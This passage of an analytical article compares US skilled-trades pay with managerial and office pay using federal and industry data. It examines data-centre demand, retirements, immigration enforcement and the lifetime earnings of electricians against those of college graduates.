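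Pay in the professional jobs between those two is mixed. In federal medians listed by the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026), male bookkeeping clerks earned $1,196 a week and female ones $1,011, both less than an electrician. Human resources workers earned more, at $1,763 for men and $1,425 for women. Male craftsmen already earned more than male clerks in 1969.

### The current ratio

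Managers earned 1.69 times as much as construction workers in 2025 and 1.57 times as much as repair workers. In 1969, they earned 1.35 times as much as craftsmen. On these figures, the gap is much wider than at the end of the narrow-gap era and slightly wider than in 2000.

| Managers' weekly pay as a multiple of | 2000 | 2006 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction workers | 1.62 | 1.82 | – | 1.69 |
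| Installation, maintenance and repair workers | 1.49 | 1.52 | – | 1.57 |
| Electricians | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.34 |

Three differences in definition affect the comparison with 1969. The first, as with the 2000 figures, is that the 1969 ratio covers only men. BLS reports men's pay for a broader group that includes business and finance specialists as well as managers. In the third quarter of 2026, men in that group earned 1.69 times as much as men in construction, compared with 1.56 for both sexes together, according to BLS's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Counting only men would therefore widen today's gap.

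The second difference has the opposite effect. The 1970 census put laborers in a separate group from craftsmen, but today's construction group includes 1.1 million construction laborers, who earn much less than electricians. Leaving them out would narrow the gap. The third difference is that the 1969 figure includes business owners, whereas the current household survey leaves out everyone who is self-employed, such as a plumber who owns a profitable firm.

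The electricians' ratio avoids the problem of laborers, and at 1.34 it is almost the same as the 1969 figure for all craftsmen. But electricians are among the better-paid tradespeople, so the old gap hasn't necessarily returned.

Managers are much further ahead in employers' reports. In BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the median manager earned $60.83 an hour in May 2025, twice the electricians' $30.38 and 2.1 times the median in both construction and repair. This survey leaves out overtime, which is common in the trades. It also counts only 11.1 million managers, compared with 15.6 million full-time managers in the household survey. Many people who tell an interviewer they manage a shop or a team probably have jobs that their employers classify as something else. If those people earn less than other managers, they lower the household survey's median for managers.

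Payscale, which sells pay data to employers, put median pay in the skilled trades at $57,000 a year in 2026, below the $62,608 for all full-time workers. Both numbers appear to be weekly medians from the household survey multiplied by 52. The $57,000 matches the median for construction and extraction, a group that includes laborers and excludes mechanics. By the same calculation, repair workers earned about $61,400 and electricians about $71,600, so Payscale's comparison holds for construction workers as a group but not for electricians.

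The typical tradesman now earns less relative to other men than he did in 1969. That year the median craftsman earned 2.5 percent more than the median man who worked all year, according to the Census Bureau's *1970 Census of Population, Supplementary Report*. In the third quarter of 2026, the median man in construction earned 13 percent less than the median man working full time, and the median man in repair earned 7 percent less.

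### Pay growth since 2022

The table gives median weekly pay for full-time employees. Prices rose about 10 percent between 2022 and 2025. The 2022 figures for the three broad groups come from BLS. The construction group also includes repair workers and a small number of farm workers.

| Group | 2022 | 2025 | Growth | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $1,658 | $1,847 | 11% | 1% |
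| Management, business and finance | $1,569 | $1,760 | 12% | 2% |
| Construction, maintenance and farming | $965 | $1,101 | 14% | 4% |
| Office and administrative support | $847 | $981 | 16% | 5% |
| Electricians | $1,116 | $1,376 | 23% | 12% |

Managers' pay rose slightly more slowly than trades workers' pay over these years. But pay rose faster for office support workers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, than for construction and repair workers. That does not fit a simple account in which AI lowers clerks' pay and raises plumbers'. The most likely reason for the clerks' larger gains is that they are fairly low-paid, and low wages rose fastest after the pandemic.

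The trades look much weaker in the employer survey, BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. The next table compares its median wages for May 2023 and May 2025. Prices rose about 5.6 percent between the two dates.

| Trade | May 2023 | May 2025 | Growth | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $61,590 | $63,190 | 2.6% | −3% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | $61,550 | $63,800 | 3.7% | −2% |
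| Heating and cooling mechanics | $57,300 | $61,010 | 6.5% | 1% |

Plumbers' median pay was $60,090 in 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Plumbing industry statistics 2026*. By May 2025 it had risen 6 percent, but its buying power had fallen about 3 percent.

Electricians' real pay rose 12 percent in three years according to the household survey, but fell 3 percent in two years according to the employer survey. More than half of the household survey's increase came in a single year, when the median jumped from $1,214 to $1,376. Each month, that survey asks roughly a quarter of its 60,000 households about earnings, and fewer than one full-time employee in a hundred is an electrician, so the electricians' median depends on a small sample. It also fell 7 percent in 2014 for no obvious reason. The employer survey is much larger, but it pools three years of responses and leaves out overtime,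 so it would miss most of a sudden increase in pay from longer shifts. Electricians' actual pay growth is probably between the two estimates.

Construction managers' pay rose 7.5 percent in the year to May 2025, while electricians' and plumbers' rose 1.3 percent, according to *The State of U.S. Construction Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), which the staffing firm Amtec compiled from the employer survey. The construction managers' median was about $115,000, or 1.8 times the electricians'. The median for supervisors who stay in the trades was lower, at $80,000 in the construction industry, and a quarter of them earned at least $101,220, according to NAHB (2026), the home builders' association.

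The latest year has been better for the trades. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, median weekly pay rose 5.1 percent in construction, 3.4 percent in repair and 2.2 percent in management, business and finance, while prices rose 3.5 percent. Median pay rose 7.9 percent for factory production workers, the federal category that includes welders. Among men, pay in management, business and finance did not rise.

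Some of the construction workers' gain may come from a change in who was employed rather than from raises. The number of full-time construction employees fell 7.5 percent over the same year, from 6.76 million to 6.25 million. If most of those who left were low-paid laborers, their departure would have raised the median. New population estimates, which the Census Bureau introduces every January, could account for part of the drop in employment.

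Payscale's 2026 data show modest raises in the trades, averaging 3.8 percent compared with 3.5 percent across all industries. One job, refrigeration technician, pulled up the trades average with a raise of 8.6 percent. Entry-level electricians got 3.9 percent, while the two more senior grades got 1.2 and 1.6 percent. Mid-level plumbers got 0.8 percent, far less than inflation.

### How an electrician reaches six figures

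The highest-paid tenth of electricians earned more than $108,510 in May 2025, according to BLS's *Electricians*, so somewhat more than one electrician in ten had base pay of at least $100,000. A smaller share of carpenters earn that much. Fortune (2026) quotes a home builder who says that lead carpenters in California can earn about $104,000, but nationally the median carpenter earns $60,950 and the top quarter earn $77,390 or more, according to NAHB. Elevator installers have median pay of $109,910, but there are only about 24,000 of them.

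An electrician earning the median hourly wage could make $100,000 a year by working roughly 56 hours a week for fifty weeks, with about 16 of those hours paid at time and a half. Without overtime, making $100,000 in a standard 2,080-hour year takes a wage of $48.08 an hour. Electricians in Oregon, the highest-paying state, average $47.96, according to the trade magazine EC&M. Union agreements in expensive cities can set rates above that level, which is why union electricians in news stories so often earn six figures.

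Blue-collar jobs at data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, offer both high rates and long hours. *The labor market doesn't just have a skills gap* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the job site Indeed found hourly pay in these jobs was 42 percent higher than in its other postings. If the whole premium applied to a median electrician, the hourly rate would be about $43 and annual base pay about $89,700. Ten hours of overtime a week would add about $32,400, bringing the total to $122,100. Just over half of that total is ordinary base pay, about a fifth is the data-center premium, and about a quarter is overtime.

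The premium for the same work is probably smaller than 42 percent. Data centers hire many electricians and pipefitters, while other postings include many lower-paid jobs, so the comparison partly reflects a different mix of occupations. Crews who travel to a remote site also often receive a daily allowance for food and lodging. The allowance makes their total pay look larger, but much of it covers costs that an electrician working near home does not have.

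### Demand from data centers

Electricians are the hardest construction workers to hire, followed by heating and cooling technicians, pipefitters and welders, according to the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade association. *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) reports on the AGC's survey of 1,830 respondents in July and August 2026. Of the 28 percent who had worked on a data center in the past year, 58 percent said such projects had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49 percent reported more pressure on wages.

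BLS expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 between 2025 and 2035, or 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. It names data centers and the power grid they draw on as reasons but does not say how many of the new jobs they account for. It projects 72,700 openings a year, of which about 7,600 come from growth. The rest come from people retiring or changing occupations.

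A ten-year projection can miss a short peak in demand. Suppose data centers suddenly need 50,000 more electricians, about 7 percent of the 757,220 that employers reported in May 2025, and no new ones qualify in time. With Althoff and Reichardt's elasticity between occupations, electricians' relative pay would rise by about 4 percent. A manager who had earned 50 percent more than an electrician would then earn about 44 percent more. The gain would last only as long as the construction.

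Macrina Wilkins, who directs market research at AGC, argues that contractors can't solve the shortage by paying more, because higher wages only move the same electricians from one employer to another. This is largely true over the length of a single project, since an apprenticeship takes four or five years. Over a decade, higher pay also attracts apprentices and persuades older electricians to stay. Most of the firms had openings, and more than eight in ten had raised base pay by at least as much as the year before. But in the employer survey, electricians' pay rose 1.3 percent in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a severe national shortage. The shortage may be concentrated in a few places and specialties, or contractors may prefer to wait for workers rather than raise everyone's rate.

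### Telling a building boom from a change in the value of skills

The AI-driven data-center boom raises electricians' pay by increasing demand for a few trades in certain places while companies are building. In economists' models, AI instead makes office skills less scarce. This would raise the relative pay of people with manual skills everywhere, including car mechanics who don't work on data centers, and the gain would last as long as software remained better at office work than machines were at repairs.

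Researchers could separate the two by comparing places. For each metropolitan area, they could estimate

growth in electricians' relative pay = a + b × data-center construction per electrician

where relative pay means pay compared with local office workers. The term b measures the boom. The term a is what happened where nobody was building data centers, so it is the most that a general change in the value of skills could explain. The weakness of this test is that electricians travel. If crews from Ohio go to Virginia for the higher rate, electricians become scarce in Ohio too, and some of the boom shows up in a.

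Comparing trades would help with that problem. Car mechanics and appliance repairers have hands-on skills that software lacks, but data centers hardly need these workers. If their pay rose relative to office pay as fast as electricians' did, the boom could not be the main cause. A third test is whether electricians' pay falls back after construction slows, as it would if the boom had raised it, or stays up, as it would if AI had.

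Payscale expects work under the 2021 federal infrastructure law to peak in 2027 or 2028 and to add more than 300,000 construction jobs. If data-center building slowed as that work ended, pay could drop for reasons largely unrelated to either explanation.

The existing evidence points more toward shortages in particular trades than toward a general rise in the value of manual skill. In Payscale's figures, raises ranged from 0.4 percent for fire alarm technicians to 8.6 percent for refrigeration technicians, and a general rise should have made them more similar. One year of data from one company can't settle the question, however. Both could also be happening, with large differences between trades hiding a small general gain.

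### Retirements, apprentices and immigration

The usual argument for higher pay in the trades is that a generation of workers is retiring. Payscale reports that an estimated 30 percent of union electricians will reach retirement age in the next decade. If the same share applied to all 821,000 electrician jobs, retirements would create about 25,000 openings a year, a third of the total that BLS projects. Most of the other openings would come from electricians leaving for different work.

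Trade workers as a whole are only slightly older than other workers. Skilled Trades Report's *America's Skilled Trades Dashboard*, which uses a broad definition that includes many factory and transport jobs, puts 24 percent of trade workers at 55 or older. Among all full-time employees, the share is 21 percent, according to BLS. Office employers face nearly the same rate of retirement, although AI may let them leave more of the jobs unfilled.

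Payscale also cites a McKinsey projection that 26,000 net new workers a year will enter the trades, against 584,000 openings. The two numbers are not comparable, because openings include replacements for workers who leave, while the net figure subtracts those workers. A fair comparison would use the total number of people who enter a trade each year, which is far more than 26,000.

Young people's interest in the trades is growing from a low base. Fortune reports that the number of Generation Z students in construction trades rose 23 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that enrollment in heating, cooling and vehicle repair programs rose 7 percent. Those who went on to a four- or five-year apprenticeship will qualify between about 2027 and 2029, and some may do so as the data-center boom fades. But Payscale cites a finding that 74 percent of people aged 18 to 20 would still choose a college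 degree over vocational school. Fortune also cites a FlexJobs report in which 62 percent of white-collar workers said they would switch to a trade for more stability and better pay. Because the question included better pay, the result is weak evidence of how many would start again on an apprentice's wage.

Licensing requirements slow entry into the skilled trades. In construction, licensed workers' median pay was $1,414 a week in 2025, 39 percent more than that of workers without a license or certificate. In repair, the gap was 14 percent. Much of the construction gap exists because electricians and plumbers usually need a license and laborers don't, so the figures do not measure how much a license raises one person's pay.

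Immigration enforcement is reducing the supply of construction workers faster than any of this adds to it. Wilkins estimated that foreign-born workers hold about a third of construction trade jobs. In the AGC survey, 29 percent of respondents reported some effect from enforcement in the previous six months. Twelve percent said workers had left or not turned up because of actual or rumored enforcement, and 16 percent said subcontractors had lost workers. Enforcement could raise or lower electricians' pay. A shortage of electricians would raise it, but sites that lose framers and roofers have less work for electricians.

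### Unemployment with and without a degree

In September 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a think tank that studies the job market, reported that the unemployment gap between workers with and without a college education had shrunk. Newspapers took this as evidence of a blue-collar boom. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?*, objects that unemployment is still about 4.7 percent for workers with no college education and 2.7 percent for the college-educated, and that more than a third of the jobs added in the latest official report were in low-wage sectors such as food service.

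Both readings are consistent with the data. Unemployment among people without degrees is the lowest in decades, but it is still 1.7 times the rate for graduates. Neither reading is very informative about electricians' pay. Most people without degrees do not work in a skilled trade, so their unemployment rate could fall because restaurants and warehouses were hiring, or because fewer immigrants were looking for work. The gap between the two rates could also narrow because graduates were finding it harder to get a first job, which would fit the weaker pay and hiring in exposed office jobs.

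### Earnings over a working life

Jesse Smith, the tradesman whose essay questions the enthusiasm for trades, thinks a high school graduate who can finish a degree should usually do so. The federal medians allow a rough check. Someone who leaves school at 18, earns $45,000 a year for four years as an apprentice and then earns the electricians' median of $71,600 until 65 would make about $3.26 million. A college graduate who earns nothing for four years, pays $2,500 a year in tuition and then earns the $91,100 median for people with at least a bachelor's degree would make about $3.91 million by the same age, or $650,000 more. Money earned early is worth more because people can invest it, and at a real interest rate of 3 percent the graduate's lead shrinks to about $240,000.

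This calculation favors the graduate because the median includes people with master's and professional degrees, who spent more years studying, and because graduates might have earned more than average without going to college. But the $71,600 favors the electrician because it includes overtime and comes from the year of the sudden jump. With the employer survey's $63,190 instead, the graduate's lead at 3 percent interest would be about $420,000.

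The result of a popular calculation by the personal finance site Money.ca depends heavily on its assumptions. It compares ten years of a lawyer's earnings, about $980,000 after the cost of schooling, with ten years of an electrician's, about $675,000. The electrician's ten years start with the apprenticeship, but the lawyer's start after law school. If both are counted from age 18, the electrician would be about $255,000 ahead at 35, and the lawyer would catch up at about 41. This uses Money.ca's assumption that a qualified electrician earns $80,000. Using the employer survey's median instead, the lawyer would catch up within a year.

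Smith also objects that the trades are hard on the body. Smith recalls older tradesmen urging apprentices to go back to school, and describes a tradesman who needs a fan at night to drown out the ringing in his ears. Deaths in these jobs often come from the work itself, as when roofers fall or line workers are electrocuted. An electrician who has to stop working at 58 instead of 65 loses about $500,000 in lifetime pay, or about $137,000 when discounted at 3 percent a year. The trades' higher injury rate therefore reduces expected earnings as well as health, and a comparison of annual wages leaves out that loss.

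People who urge the young to enter the trades reply that these averages describe careers that began decades ago. Deko Idekoba, Indeed's chief executive, told Stoller that skilled tradespeople are retiring from jobs AI can't do and too few young people are training to replace them, partly because parents don't respect the work. Maggie Hulce, another Indeed executive, thinks young people would choose differently if they knew where the demand and salaries were. Indeed is paid by employers who need to fill jobs, and a shortage of applicants costs those employers money. Still, the argument about old averages is sound, because the calculation assumes the graduate earns nearly $20,000 more every year for 43 years, and an office worker who starts in 2026 cannot count on that.

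The answer may depend more on what a person does within a trade or after a degree than on which of the two they choose. An apprentice who becomes a construction manager moves from median pay of about $63,000 to about $115,000, and would benefit from a wider pay gap between managers and tradespeople. BLS lists supervision and project management among the usual ways for electricians to advance.
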